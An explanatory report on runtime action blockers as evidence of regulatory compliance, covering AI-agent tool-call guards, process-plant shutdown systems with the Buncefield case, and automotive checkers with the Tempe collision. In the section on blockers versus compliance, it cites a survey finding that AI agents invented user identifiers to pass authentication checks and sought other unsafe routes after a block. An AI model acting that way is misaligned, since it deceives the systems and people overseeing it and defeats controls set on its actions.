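# Runtime action blockers as evidence of regulatory compliance

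## What a runtime action blocker is and how compliance is demonstrated

A runtime action blocker is a component that checks each action a system proposes during operation and stops, alters or replaces any that break a rule. The system it checks is called the guarded system. Engineers have built blockers for decades under other names, such as emergency shutdown systems in process plants and pre-trade controls at securities firms. Developers of AI agents call them guardrails or gates. Regulators have to decide whether a maker who shows that the blocker works has also shown, wholly or in part, that the product meets the law.

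### A refund limit and its four parts

Suppose a shop lets an AI agent handle complaints. An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks by calling external tools. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists refunds among the ordinary actions of customer-service agents, which they make through a payment gateway. The shop does not want its agent to pay out more than 200 euros on its own authority, so it places a check between the agent and the payment system.

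That check has four parts. The observation is the information the blocker uses, which here includes the name of the tool, the amount, the order number and perhaps the order record in the shop's database. The rule is the condition an action must meet, here that no refund may exceed 200 euros. The intervention is what the blocker does to an action that breaks the rule. Here it stops the call before any money moves, though another design might reduce the refund to 200 euros. The fallback is what happens next, such as referral to an employee who can approve the payment.

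*NOMOS* (2026), which describes a method for compiling written company policies into checks on tool calls, gives these parts an exact form. A rule consists of an identifier, a type, the set of tools it guards, a predicate (a condition that software can evaluate as true or false) and the policy sentence it enforces, word for word. A rule of the type FORBIDDEN blocks a call while its predicate holds; a PRECONDITION blocks until its predicate holds. The refund limit would look like this:

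(REF-1, FORBIDDEN, {issue_refund}, amount_exceeds_200, "Agents may not refund more than 200 euros.")

At runtime, a single function, CHECK(tool, args, facts), returns either ALLOW, or BLOCK with the rule that applied. If the agent calls issue_refund for 350 euros, the rule's predicate is true and the call fails. The agent receives an error with the rule's name and policy sentence, so it can plan another step. The facts come only from the results of real tool calls and the user's own messages, so an agent that wrongly concludes a customer has confirmed a payment cannot unlock the payment by saying so.

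As written, the limit applies to each call, so five refunds of 199 euros would pass and the shop would lose 995 euros. *Trident* (2026) describes a payment rule that allows only one successful payment. In its design, calls that no rule for the task covers go to the user for a decision, provided they pass a separate root policy. Some rules can't be checked as directly as a refund limit, where the amount is a number in the call. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) points to conditions such as "contains PII" (personally identifiable information), which only a fallible judge can evaluate. "Refund only genuine complaints" would be another such rule.

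Training the agent to respect the limit is a different measure. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes one framework that fine-tunes tool-using agents in a sandbox, with rewards based on whether an action is benign, malicious or sensitive. Such training changes how often an agent proposes a large refund, but it does not block the refunds the agent still proposes. The same is true of an instruction in the prompt, which the model processes alongside all its other input, including the customer's email. A monitor that only reports would record the 350-euro refund but not prevent it. A single setting can determine whether a system is a monitor or a blocker. The survey also covers rule engines whose operators choose whether a triggered rule blocks, logs or redirects an action, and a shop that selects "log" has only a monitor.

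### How product law works

The EU regulates products from toys and machinery to medical devices and AI systems in broadly the same way. The European Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022) explains the approach. The law sets essential requirements, which define results to attain or hazards to deal with but leave the technical solution to the maker. A blocker is therefore usually the maker's own choice, and the maker has to explain why it is enough to meet the requirements.

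The maker begins with a risk analysis, works out which requirements apply, and records in a technical file how the product meets each one. The maker then carries out a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing, alone or with an outside body, that the product meets the requirements. The Commission's guide lists eight basic procedures, or modules. Under module A, the maker checks its own product without outside involvement. Under module B, a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated for such work, examines the design or a specimen and issues a certificate. Under module G, the notified body verifies every unit. Legislators decide which modules may be used for each product, and they do not always require a notified body when the risk is serious. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the EU's AI Act, the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43* prescribes internal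 control without a notified body.

Whichever route applies, the maker signs a declaration of conformity, takes responsibility for the product and affixes the CE marking. The European Commission calls that marking a "key indicator (but not proof)" of compliance.

Checks continue after sale. National market surveillance authorities sample products, usually starting with the paperwork and moving to laboratory tests if they see reason to. They can demand the technical file, which the maker must usually keep for ten years. Where they need it to assess compliance, they can also demand access to embedded software, which would include a blocker's code. If they find a fault, they normally give the maker at least ten working days to respond, and can then require a correction, withdrawal or recall. They can also act against a product that meets every requirement but still presents a risk. So the evidence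 about a blocker may be read by both an assessor before launch and an investigator years later, perhaps after an accident. If the maker has redesigned and reassessed the product in between, the file has to cover each version.

### Four legal weights

A blocker can carry one of four legal weights in such a process, and similar software may carry a different one in each industry.

Sometimes the law requires a blocker. Securities regulators, for example, require firms to run automatic checks on orders before they reach the market. The firm then cannot argue that some other measure would do as well. It must have the control and be able to show that it works. An authority that alleges a breach generally has to prove only that the control was missing or defective, not that anyone was harmed. Having the control satisfies that duty but not the firm's other duties.

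A blocker may instead follow a harmonised standard, a European standard that the European Commission has requested in support of an EU law. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a product that follows it meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission's answers to common questions about AI standards explain that this presumption of conformity moves the burden of proof to public authorities, who have to disprove conformity. The Commission does its own checks before deciding whether to cite a standard, and member states or the European Parliament can object.

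Article 40 of the AI Act, which *AI Act Documents* reproduces, grants the presumption of conformity only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". KAN's *Presumption of conformity*, a note from the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, warns that even a standard cited in the Official Journal may not cover every necessary aspect. The maker must still assess all the risks of its product, including those the standard leaves out. A maker who follows a cited standard for building a blocker against one hazard gains the presumption for that hazard only, and if the standard doesn't cover blockers, even an excellent one gains no presumption. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, reports that the Commission proposed in October 2026 to replace the regulation on which harmonised standards rest. The proposal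 would also clarify the use of "common specifications" as a back-up when standards are not ready, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

An accepted means of compliance, found mostly in aviation, is a method that an authority has said it will accept for showing that a product meets a rule. The authority decides whether the product complies, and the burden of proof stays with the applicant throughout. An applicant that uses the accepted method must show that it built and tested the blocker as the method prescribes, but does not have to persuade anyone that a blocker of that design is adequate. Applicants can usually propose their own method instead, but must then also argue that it is adequate.

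In the remaining case, the blocker is one item of evidence in a technical file or a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to the European Commission, makers who do not use harmonised standards must demonstrate conformity themselves and in more detail, for instance through a deeper risk assessment or an analysis of the gaps between their chosen specification and the legal requirements. Some makers have no choice, since Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, notes that they need alternative measures whenever no harmonised standard exists or the existing one has fallen behind the state of the art. The maker weighs the evidence under self-assessment, and a notified body does so where the law requires one. In either case, a market surveillance authority may also weigh it later.

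### "The blocker works" and "the product complies"

The shop can show that the refund blocker works by sending it ten thousand calls and confirming that it stops every refund above 200 euros and lets the others through. Compliance also requires what engineers call complete mediation, which means that every refund has to pass through the blocker, with no second route such as a voucher tool or a direct bank transfer. The rule also has to describe the conduct that the law forbids, a requirement called coverage. The 200-euro limit is the shop's own policy and may not correspond to any legal duty.

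A limit on payments leaves some legal duties unaddressed. For customer-service agents, Nannini and colleagues list the EU's data protection regulation and the AI Act's transparency obligations, which include telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. A shop whose blocker has never failed still breaches the disclosure duty if its agent poses as a human employee. The blocker can also contribute to a breach. If consumer law entitles a customer to a 350-euro refund and the blocker's fallback is simply to refuse, the shop is withholding money it owes even though the blocker worked as designed.

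*Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that AI agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, even where enforcement intercepted up to 94 per cent of individually unsafe actions. The survey attributes this to models that produced false user identifiers to get past authentication checks and found other unsafe routes after a block. The 5 per cent figure does not measure legal compliance, because a harmless but incorrect result also counts as a failure. However, *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that small checks on tool arguments and database state could raise task success by preventing silent data errors from which the agent could not have recovered. For an assessor, the more useful finding is that models found other unsafe routes after a block, so a high count of blocked actions reveals little about the actions that went through.

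An action can also be wrong while satisfying every rule. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) notes that a software edit may violate no policy and follow every required order of tools, although the agent has never established that the change is needed. In the shop, the equivalent is a 150-euro refund for a parcel that did arrive. Mathematical proof does not rule out this problem either. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, "certified" means that a blocker enforces its policy relative to fixed predicates, or keeps risk within a bound under stated statistical assumptions. Whether those predicates capture the legal duty is a separate question for lawyers as much as engineers.

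### Why an assessor may ask for something better than a blocker

Safety law ranks the ways of dealing with a risk. The European Commission's *Article 9* page sets out the AI Act's order for high-risk systems. The provider first eliminates or reduces risks through design, as far as technically feasible, then adds mitigation and control measures where appropriate for risks it cannot eliminate. It also gives information to the organisations that use the system and, where appropriate, trains them. EU rules for machinery and medical devices follow the same order, with removal of the hazard by design first, then protective measures, then warnings. Removal comes first because a hazard that no longer exists cannot return through a fault, whereas a protective device can fail and people can ignore a warning.

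A blocker is normally a protective measure, because the guarded system can still propose the harmful action. An assessor may therefore ask why the maker did not design the hazard out. The shop could have withheld payment access from its agent and had it draft refunds for staff to send. Nannini and colleagues cite a comparable example from the draft European cybersecurity standard for AI, in which an email agent needs to read messages but not to send or delete them. The shop might answer that the agent's whole purpose is to pay small refunds without delay, and that the payment tool handles all amounts alike. If true, that is a respectable answer, and a much stronger one than saying a blocker was cheaper to add at the end.

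It is not always clear whether a measure counts as design or protection. If the payment provider issues the agent credentials that cannot move more than 200 euros at a time, one assessor might treat this as a capability the agent lacks, and another as a blocker located at the provider. The label probably matters less than the fact that the agent has fewer ways around the limit. Either way, some residual risk remains, such as a run of 199-euro refunds to a fraudster, and Article 9 requires that risk to be acceptable for each hazard and for the system overall.

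## Emergency shutdown systems in process plants under IEC 61508

An overflowing tank or an overheating reactor at a refinery, chemical works or fuel depot can injure many people at once. Operators install blockers that shut down part of the plant before either happens. Engineers call each blocker a safety instrumented function, and a group of them a safety instrumented system. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety systems built from electrical, electronic or programmable parts, and IEC 61511 adapts it to the process industries.

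### How a shutdown overrides the control system

On a petrol storage tank, for example, an ordinary control system reads a level gauge and opens or closes an inlet valve to keep the level within its working range. The safety instrumented function has its own sensor at a higher level, its own logic unit and a second valve on the same inlet pipe. When petrol reaches the sensor, the logic unit cuts the power that holds the second valve open, and a spring closes it. Because the valves are in series, this stops the flow even if the control system is still sending an "open" command to the first valve. A power cut or a broken wire also closes the second valve, so many faults in the blocker stop the delivery instead of leaving the tank unprotected.

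The tank's blocker measures the petrol level, whereas the refund blocker described earlier checks a proposed action. The tank's blocker therefore works the same way whether a software error, a jammed valve or a tired operator caused the level to rise. But it acts only after the level has risen, so someone has to set the trip point low enough for the valve to close before the tank overflows.

Plants install process control systems mainly for economic reasons, according to guidance from Great Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). An operator need not build the control system to the same grade as the safety function, provided the two are sufficiently independent and the risk analysis assumes a pessimistic failure rate for the control system.

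### Safety integrity levels

HSE does not let operators claim fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour for an ordinary control system. That is 0.088 failures over the 8,760 hours in a year, or about one every eleven years. Suppose each failure would overfill the tank, and the operator's risk analysis sets a limit of one overfill in 10,000 years. The blocker may then fail on no more than about one in 880 demands (occasions when it has to act).

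IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). A function's level depends on its average probability of failure on demand if it faces a demand no more than once a year, and on its rate of dangerous failures per hour if demands are more frequent.

| SIL | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous demand) |
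|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The tank needs a risk reduction factor of about 880, which lies in the SIL 2 band. The SIL applies to the whole function, from sensor to valve. Manufacturers sell parts with SIL certificates, but HSE warns that the operator must still confirm that the complete function reaches its required level. The valve and its actuator are often the least reliable parts.

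### One channel and two

Suppose the sensor, logic unit and valve together have a rate λ of 10⁻⁶ dangerous undetected failures per hour. These are failures that disable the function without any self-check revealing them. A technician tests the function once a year, so the test interval T is 8,760 hours. Just after a test, the probability that the function has failed is close to zero. It then rises almost in a straight line and reaches λT just before the next test. The average is half of that:

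PFDavg ≈ λT/2 = 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻³

This blocker is in the SIL 2 band, with a risk reduction factor of about 230. The tank needs a factor of 880, which is also in the SIL 2 band, so a function can have the right SIL and still miss the target set in the risk analysis. With this blocker, the tank would overflow about once in 2,600 years.

The operator could add a second complete channel, so that either one can stop the flow. If the channels failed independently, the probability that both had failed at time t would be (λt)². Its average over the year is (λT)²/3, or about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, which would put the pair in the SIL 4 band. Real channels have shared weaknesses. The same deposit can jam both valves, and the same technician can miscalibrate both sensors. Engineers represent this by a factor β, the share of dangerous failures that disable both channels together. With β at 10 per cent:

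PFDavg ≈ ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2 ≈ 0.2 × 10⁻⁴ + 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 4.6 × 10⁻⁴

The pair is therefore in the SIL 3 band, and the tank would overflow about once in 25,000 years. Common causes account for about 95 per cent of the remaining failure probability. A third identical channel would barely help, because the common-cause term would stay at 4.4 × 10⁻⁴. Using different technology in each channel, physically separating the channels or testing them more often would help more.

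Multiplying the control system's failure rate by the blocker's failure probability is likewise valid only if the two fail independently. If both read the same level gauge, a stuck gauge would both cause an overfill and prevent the shutdown. HSE's guidance on independence therefore extends beyond hardware to power supplies, cable routes, maintenance procedures and staff.

### What the standards require beyond the calculation

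The formulas assume that each yearly test finds every hidden failure and that someone then repairs it. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems* explains that tests fall short because some parts cannot survive a test, some cannot be tested while the plant is running, and some test methods miss particular faults. If the yearly test on the single channel misses 10 per cent of dangerous failures, and these stay hidden over a twenty-year life, the average probability of failure rises from 4.4 × 10⁻³ to about 1.3 × 10⁻². This lowers the function to SIL 1, even though its owner has a passing record for every yearly test.

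The calculation also covers only random failures, such as a component wearing out. A wrong trip point or a programming error is a systematic failure, which will recur in the same circumstances until someone changes the design, so a failure rate per hour does not describe it well. IEC 61508 addresses systematic failures through systematic capability, a rating from 1 to 4 that reflects the rigour of the methods used to specify, design, code and check a component. This rating matters for any software blocker, because software does not wear out and all its failures are systematic.

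Architectural limits in the standards guard against optimistic failure data by setting a minimum hardware fault tolerance, which is the number of faults a function must survive. Under IEC 61511, a SIL 3 function normally has to survive one fault, so a single channel does not qualify however low its calculated failure probability. In a functional safety assessment, people who did not design the system judge whether it achieves the required safety. Under IEC 61508, the recommended independence increases with the SIL, from a separate person at SIL 1 to a separate organisation at SIL 4. HSE's *Discipline guidance* points out that roughly half of IEC 61511's provisions concern management rather than technology.

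### The cap on credit for ordinary control

IEC 61511 limits the credit operators can take for the control system as a safeguard, even though it prevents most upsets before the blocker has to act. Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast*, from an engineering consultancy, explains that operators can credit an ordinary control system with a risk reduction factor of at most 10 as a protection layer. Adding a second controller on hot standby does not raise this limit. HSE likewise describes duplicate control processors of identical design as extremely vulnerable to common-cause failures.

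The standard also applies the floor of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour when a control failure starts the accident. An operator claiming a lower rate has to treat the controller as a safety system, with all the work that involves. Kenexis calls this probably the most disputed sentence in IEC 61511. The objection is understandable, since a plant may have run for decades without a dangerous control failure. But the controller may have had few opportunities to fail dangerously in that time, and its software and settings change more often than those of a shutdown system.

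HSE also limits the credit given to human operators, typically assuming that an operator fails to take the correct action on one demand in ten, or one in a hundred at best if exceptional care has gone into alarms, instructions and training. The reliability estimate for a blocker that falls back on a call to the control room has to include that failure rate.

### Legal status in Britain and the EU

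In Britain, an employer whose shutdown system meets its SIL must still comply with the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to protect people so far as is reasonably practicable. According to HSE, an employer may decline a further measure only if the money, time or trouble it would take is grossly disproportionate to the risk. In a prosecution, the employer must prove under section 40 of the Act that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

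HSE recognises IEC 61511 as relevant good practice for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, and its proof-testing guidance also names IEC 61508. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) defines good practice as standards that HSE has judged to satisfy the law when a company applies them appropriately to a relevant case. Inspectors may accept compliance with such a standard as sufficient, and do not normally accept less protection than it would give. A company can take another approach if it shows that the risk is no greater. Following the standard may not be sufficient where an accident could harm many people and the standard does not fully cover the circumstances.

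IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 have a weaker legal status than an Approved Code of Practice, a type of official code that has two effects under the Act that the standards lack. Following such a code is enough to comply with the law on the matters it covers, and a court will find an employer who ignored it at fault unless the employer proves compliance by other means.

EN 61508 and EN 61511, the European editions of IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, do not give a presumption of conformity, because the Official Journal does not cite them under any product law. The EU's Seveso III Directive on major accident hazards does not provide for such a presumption, because it regulates the operators of sites and not the makers of products. Machine builders can obtain one from other standards, such as EN ISO 13849-1 on the safety-related parts of control systems. For a plant operator, a SIL calculation is evidence in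 a safety report. An inspector who recognises the method will probably give it considerable weight, but can still ask whether the installed function matches the calculation.

### Buncefield

Automatic shutdown failed at the Buncefield oil depot north of London. *Buncefield*, the COMAH Competent Authority's official report, published by HSE and the Environment Agency in 2011, describes Tank 912, which held up to 6 million litres. The tank had a gauge with three alarms for the control room and an independent high-level switch, set above the alarm levels, that was meant to close the incoming pipelines automatically.

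Petrol began to flow into the tank at 18:50 on Saturday 10 December 2005. At 03:05 the next morning the gauge stuck and its reading stopped rising, so none of the three alarms could sound. The independent switch did not operate either. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from the roof vents. More than 250,000 litres escaped and formed a vapour cloud about 360 metres across. At 06:01 someone pressed the fire alarm, which started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion and fire injured more than 40 people but killed nobody. The fire burned for five days.

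The switch had been in place for less than eighteen months. Technicians could test it without raising the petrol level by lifting a lever, which simulated a full tank. The lever was horizontal in normal operation. The lower position was useful only when a customer had installed the switch to detect low levels. On Tank 912 that position disabled the switch, and a padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, did not explain this, and the contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and did not fit it. Without the padlock, the lever could stay in the lower position after a test or fall into it.

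The formula λT/2 assumes that a test leaves the function working. At Buncefield, a technician could run the test, see the alarm circuit respond and still leave the switch disabled, so its probability of failure would be 1 until the next visit. HSE's guidance on control systems calls for procedures that state how technicians return a sensor to service after a test and how they verify this.

The gauge and the switch were separate devices, but one contractor had installed the switch and maintained the gauge, and the same managers oversaw both. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, and no one had found the cause. In 2004 the operator had kept Tank 912 in use for about three months with a switch it knew was not working. A red emergency stop button on the control room screen had never been connected, and some supervisors did not know this.

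On paper, the site's safety report required a formal review before anyone replaced critical equipment, but nobody carried one out when the new switch arrived. Auditors checked that management systems existed but did not establish whether staff used them. In 2010 a court fined five companies a total of about £4.35 million and ordered them to pay £4.08 million in costs. The site's operator, Hertfordshire Oil Storage Limited, was guilty of failing to take all measures necessary to prevent a major accident, even though the tank had a shutdown switch. TAV later added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below the horizontal, which removes the fault by design.

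### Conventional shutdowns around AI-controlled equipment

Engineers have been reluctant to put AI inside safety functions. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reports that the software part of IEC 61508 does not recommend AI at SIL 2 or above. The relevant entry covers only AI used to correct faults, but machine learning also fits poorly with a standard that calls for engineers to write a specification and verify the code against it. A conventional blocker can avoid this difficulty, because the AI can control the plant while older technology performs the shutdown.

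*Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) covers the use of non-AI safety functions to protect AI-controlled equipment, the use of AI inside a safety function, and the use of AI to develop one. Its control measures include a supervision function that uses constraints to keep a system's behaviour within safe limits. It treats safety functions as protective measures, which rank below inherently safe design. Because it is a technical report, it sets no requirements, so a maker cannot claim to conform to it.

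The report classifies AI by its role. Levels A1 and A2 cover AI within a safety-related system, and B1 and B2 cover AI used to develop one. Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, and level D covers AI that cannot affect it because of sufficient segregation and control of its behaviour. A separate scale, from class I to class III, describes how far existing safety techniques can deal with the AI technology. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a level D design. Its AI predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread and informs the operators, while a conventional logic unit runs the emergency shutdown independently.

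An AI system that controls the plant is harder to place at level D, because it can change how often the blocker has to act. Suppose an AI controller that favours throughput fills the tank until the shutdown stops it, about once a month. The two-channel blocker has not changed, but almost any failure that disables both channels will now be followed by a demand within weeks. The tank would then overflow about as often as both channels fail together, which is roughly 10⁻⁷ times per hour, or once in 1,100 years instead of 25,000. Supervisors at Buncefield similarly relied on the gauge's alarms to tell them when to act. An assessor of AI-controlled equipment therefore needs to know the blocker's SIL, the demand rate, and whether a later version of the AI could change that rate. HSE's guidance treats direct process control by a learning system as novel and calls for an adequate assessment of the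 risks.

A successor that sets requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is under development. Its three parts will cover requirements, guidance and examples, and BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* states that AI and functional-safety experts are writing it in a joint working group. All three parts include conventional safety functions around systems that use AI. Parts 1 and 2 entered the work programme in May 2024. Part 3 reached the committee draft stage, and the latest milestone ISO/IEC has recorded for it is the close of the comment period on 11 April 2026. A committee draft can still change before publication, so for now an assessor has to apply IEC 61508 or IEC 61511 to the blocker and judge the AI's effect on it case by case.

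## Independent checkers in road vehicles under ISO 26262 and SOTIF

An automated car has to find other road users, predict their movements and choose a path, usually with large machine-learned models that engineers cannot verify line by line. In many designs, this complex function, called the planner, therefore proposes each manoeuvre, and a simpler blocker can veto it. The car industry often calls such a blocker a checker.

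### A veto over the planner

Suppose the planner proposes a new path ten times a second. The blocker knows the car's speed v and the distance to the nearest obstacle on the proposed path. It works out how far the car would travel before stopping, given a reaction time t and a deceleration a:

stopping distance = vt + v²/(2a)

At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the stopping distance is 4.2 + 16.1 = 20.3 metres. If the planned path would bring the car within 20.3 metres of a van stopped in its lane, the blocker rejects the path and commands braking instead. The rule takes a few lines of code, and engineers can test it at every speed without knowing why the planner chose its path.

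A safe fallback is harder to design for a car than for a process plant. Closing a valve leaves a petrol tank safe, but stopping a car in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a collision. Some designs therefore hand over to a second, simpler driving function that can reach the hard shoulder, much as some aircraft switch to a simpler flight controller. Measurement is also harder. A float can sense petrol directly, whereas a car relies on a perception system to estimate the distance to the nearest obstacle, and that estimate may be wrong.

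### How ISO 26262 splits an ASIL D requirement

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles and covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The manufacturer rates each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in the relevant situation, and how easily the driver or others could avert the harm. The result is an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, or QM, which means ordinary quality management is enough. A driverless car's failure to brake for pedestrians in town rates ASIL D. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) describes the ASIL as the degree of rigour required, for instance in testing techniques and documentation. Unlike a SIL, an ASIL is not a failure probability for the whole function.

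The maker turns the hazard into a safety goal, such as "the car must not drive into a person in its path", and every requirement derived from that goal inherits its ASIL. If the planner alone has to meet the goal, the planner has to meet ASIL D, which is hardly feasible for a large learned model. Under a procedure called ASIL decomposition, the maker can replace the requirement with two redundant ones and assign them to separate elements. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) lists the splits that the standard allows:

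| Original requirement | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C(D) + A(D), or B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
| ASIL C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
| ASIL B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |
| ASIL A | A(A) + QM(A) |

The letter in brackets records the original level. With the split B(D) + B(D), the maker develops both the planner and the blocker to ASIL B. With D(D) + QM(D), the blocker must meet the whole safety requirement, and the planner needs only the ordinary quality level. The paper gives three situations in which makers use decomposition: a complex element cannot meet a high ASIL, meeting it would cost too much, or the element comes from a supplier or project that never followed ISO 26262. All three may well apply to a large neural network.

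The split lowers only the rigour required in developing each element. The limits on random hardware failures and the requirements for testing the two elements together remain those of ASIL D.

### What the split costs

Decomposition is valid only if the elements are sufficiently independent and each could meet the safety requirement alone, according to *A Method towards the Systematic Architecting of Functionally Safe Automated Driving* (2019). A blocker that can veto only some dangerous paths does not qualify for the others. The maker must also do a dependent failure analysis to look for common causes, such as a shared power supply or software library, and for cascades, in which a fault in one element makes the other fail.

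ISO 26262 calls the absence of such cascades freedom from interference. If planner and blocker run on the same computer, the default rule is that all its software must meet the highest ASIL present. The planner would then be back at ASIL D. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) sets out the way to avoid this:

- A memory protection unit stops each partition of the software from reading or writing another's memory.
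- A central watchdog enforces the order and duration of tasks, so that a stalled planner cannot use up the blocker's computing time.
- End-to-end protection of messages between computers reveals whether any software in between has altered them.

The paper warns that this can be a big challenge in automated vehicles, which typically concentrate their functions in a central computer. *Shedding Light onto Safety Integrity Level and Basic Software Constraints* (2026) notes that integrity levels also restrict which functions can share a processor and where tasks can run, and determine how engineers must isolate memory. A maker who puts the blocker on its own small computer avoids much of this work, but every car then needs extra hardware.

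The blocker must also be fast enough. The fault-tolerant time interval is the shortest time between a fault and a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. Suppose a fault makes the planner steer towards the oncoming lane with a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², and the car is 0.8 metres from the line. The car reaches the line after √(2 × 0.8/3), or about 0.73 seconds. A blocker that starts steering back equally hard at 0.3 seconds stops the drift at 0.6 seconds, after the car has moved 27 centimetres. If the blocker starts at 0.6 seconds, the car crosses the line, because it keeps drifting while the blocker slows its sideways motion. The interval therefore has to cover detection, the decision and the car's physical response.

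### Harm without a fault

A maker can follow ISO 26262 correctly and still sell a dangerous car, because the standard covers harm caused by malfunctions. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers harm that arises while everything works as built. For example, a system with a working camera and bug-free software may fail to recognise a person in an unusual costume because nobody foresaw the case or the training data lacked it. SOTIF also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while supervising.

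SOTIF divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the maker knows about them. The maker reduces the known hazardous scenarios through design changes or limits on where the car may drive, and searches for unknown ones in simulation and on the road. It must then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. An ASIL D certificate for the blocker contributes little to that argument, because it shows only that the blocker correctly applies its rule to the obstacles reported to it. The certificate does not show that every obstacle is reported, which depends on coverage and sensing.

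Learned components make such gaps a central concern. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) treats inadequate AI outputs as a source of risk, alongside systematic and hardware errors. It describes properties of AI systems that a maker can use to build an assurance claim, and it focuses on machine learning without going into particular methods such as deep neural networks. ISO's August 2024 draft has clauses on deriving safety requirements, on data, and on architectural measures, where a blocker would naturally fit. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which is more provisional than a full international standard, and ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026.

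Makers can reduce shared perception errors by giving the blocker its own sensors, preferably of another type. They then have to decide what happens when the channels disagree. Suppose each channel misses one obstacle in 100 and raises a false alarm on one occasion in 1,000, and their errors are independent. If either of two channels can order braking, the system misses one obstacle in 10,000, but false alarms double to about two in 1,000. If two of three channels must agree, the system misses about three obstacles in 10,000, and false alarms fall to about three in a million. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) considers 2-out-of-3 redundancy.

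This approach depends mainly on the assumption that the channels are independent, but fog or darkness can affect several at once. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) applies the logic of decomposition to transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, through redundancy and diversity. Two such models trained on similar footage may well have the same blind spots, so their diversity needs separate evidence.

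### The Tempe collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had installed its own driving system in the car, a Volvo XC90, and an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. The car's system recorded no sensor or system failures during the trip, so the case falls more under SOTIF than ISO 26262.

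Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. Over the next few seconds the system classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving across the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber's car had no separate blocker of the kind described above. Even one built flawlessly to ASIL D would not have stopped the car in time if it had taken its obstacles and their predicted paths from the planner's list. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the list showed a bicycle travelling along the next lane, so the blocker would have found the lane ahead clear and approved the planner's path. The car was then doing 72 km/h about 48 metres from the point of impact, and could have stopped in about 34 metres with a reaction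 time of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 7 m/s². The list did not place the bicycle in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, so the blocker would have detected the danger no earlier than the planner. By then only about 22 metres remained, and the car needed 27 to stop at that deceleration, even with no reaction time.

Uber's engineers had also restricted the system's response to emergencies. If avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³, the system held back its braking for one second, which NTSB calls "action suppression". Uber explained that it feared false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The pause gave the software time to verify the hazard and the employee time to take over, but the system did not alert her when the pause began. If it still could not prevent the collision after the pause, it was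 designed to sound an alarm and slow the car gradually, without braking hard just to reduce the impact.

The employee had a video streaming on her phone and looked back at the road only about a second before the collision. The alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact, and she turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck the woman at 63 km/h. Removing the pause alone would have changed little, because there was a limit on how fast braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car would still have hit her at about 56 km/h.

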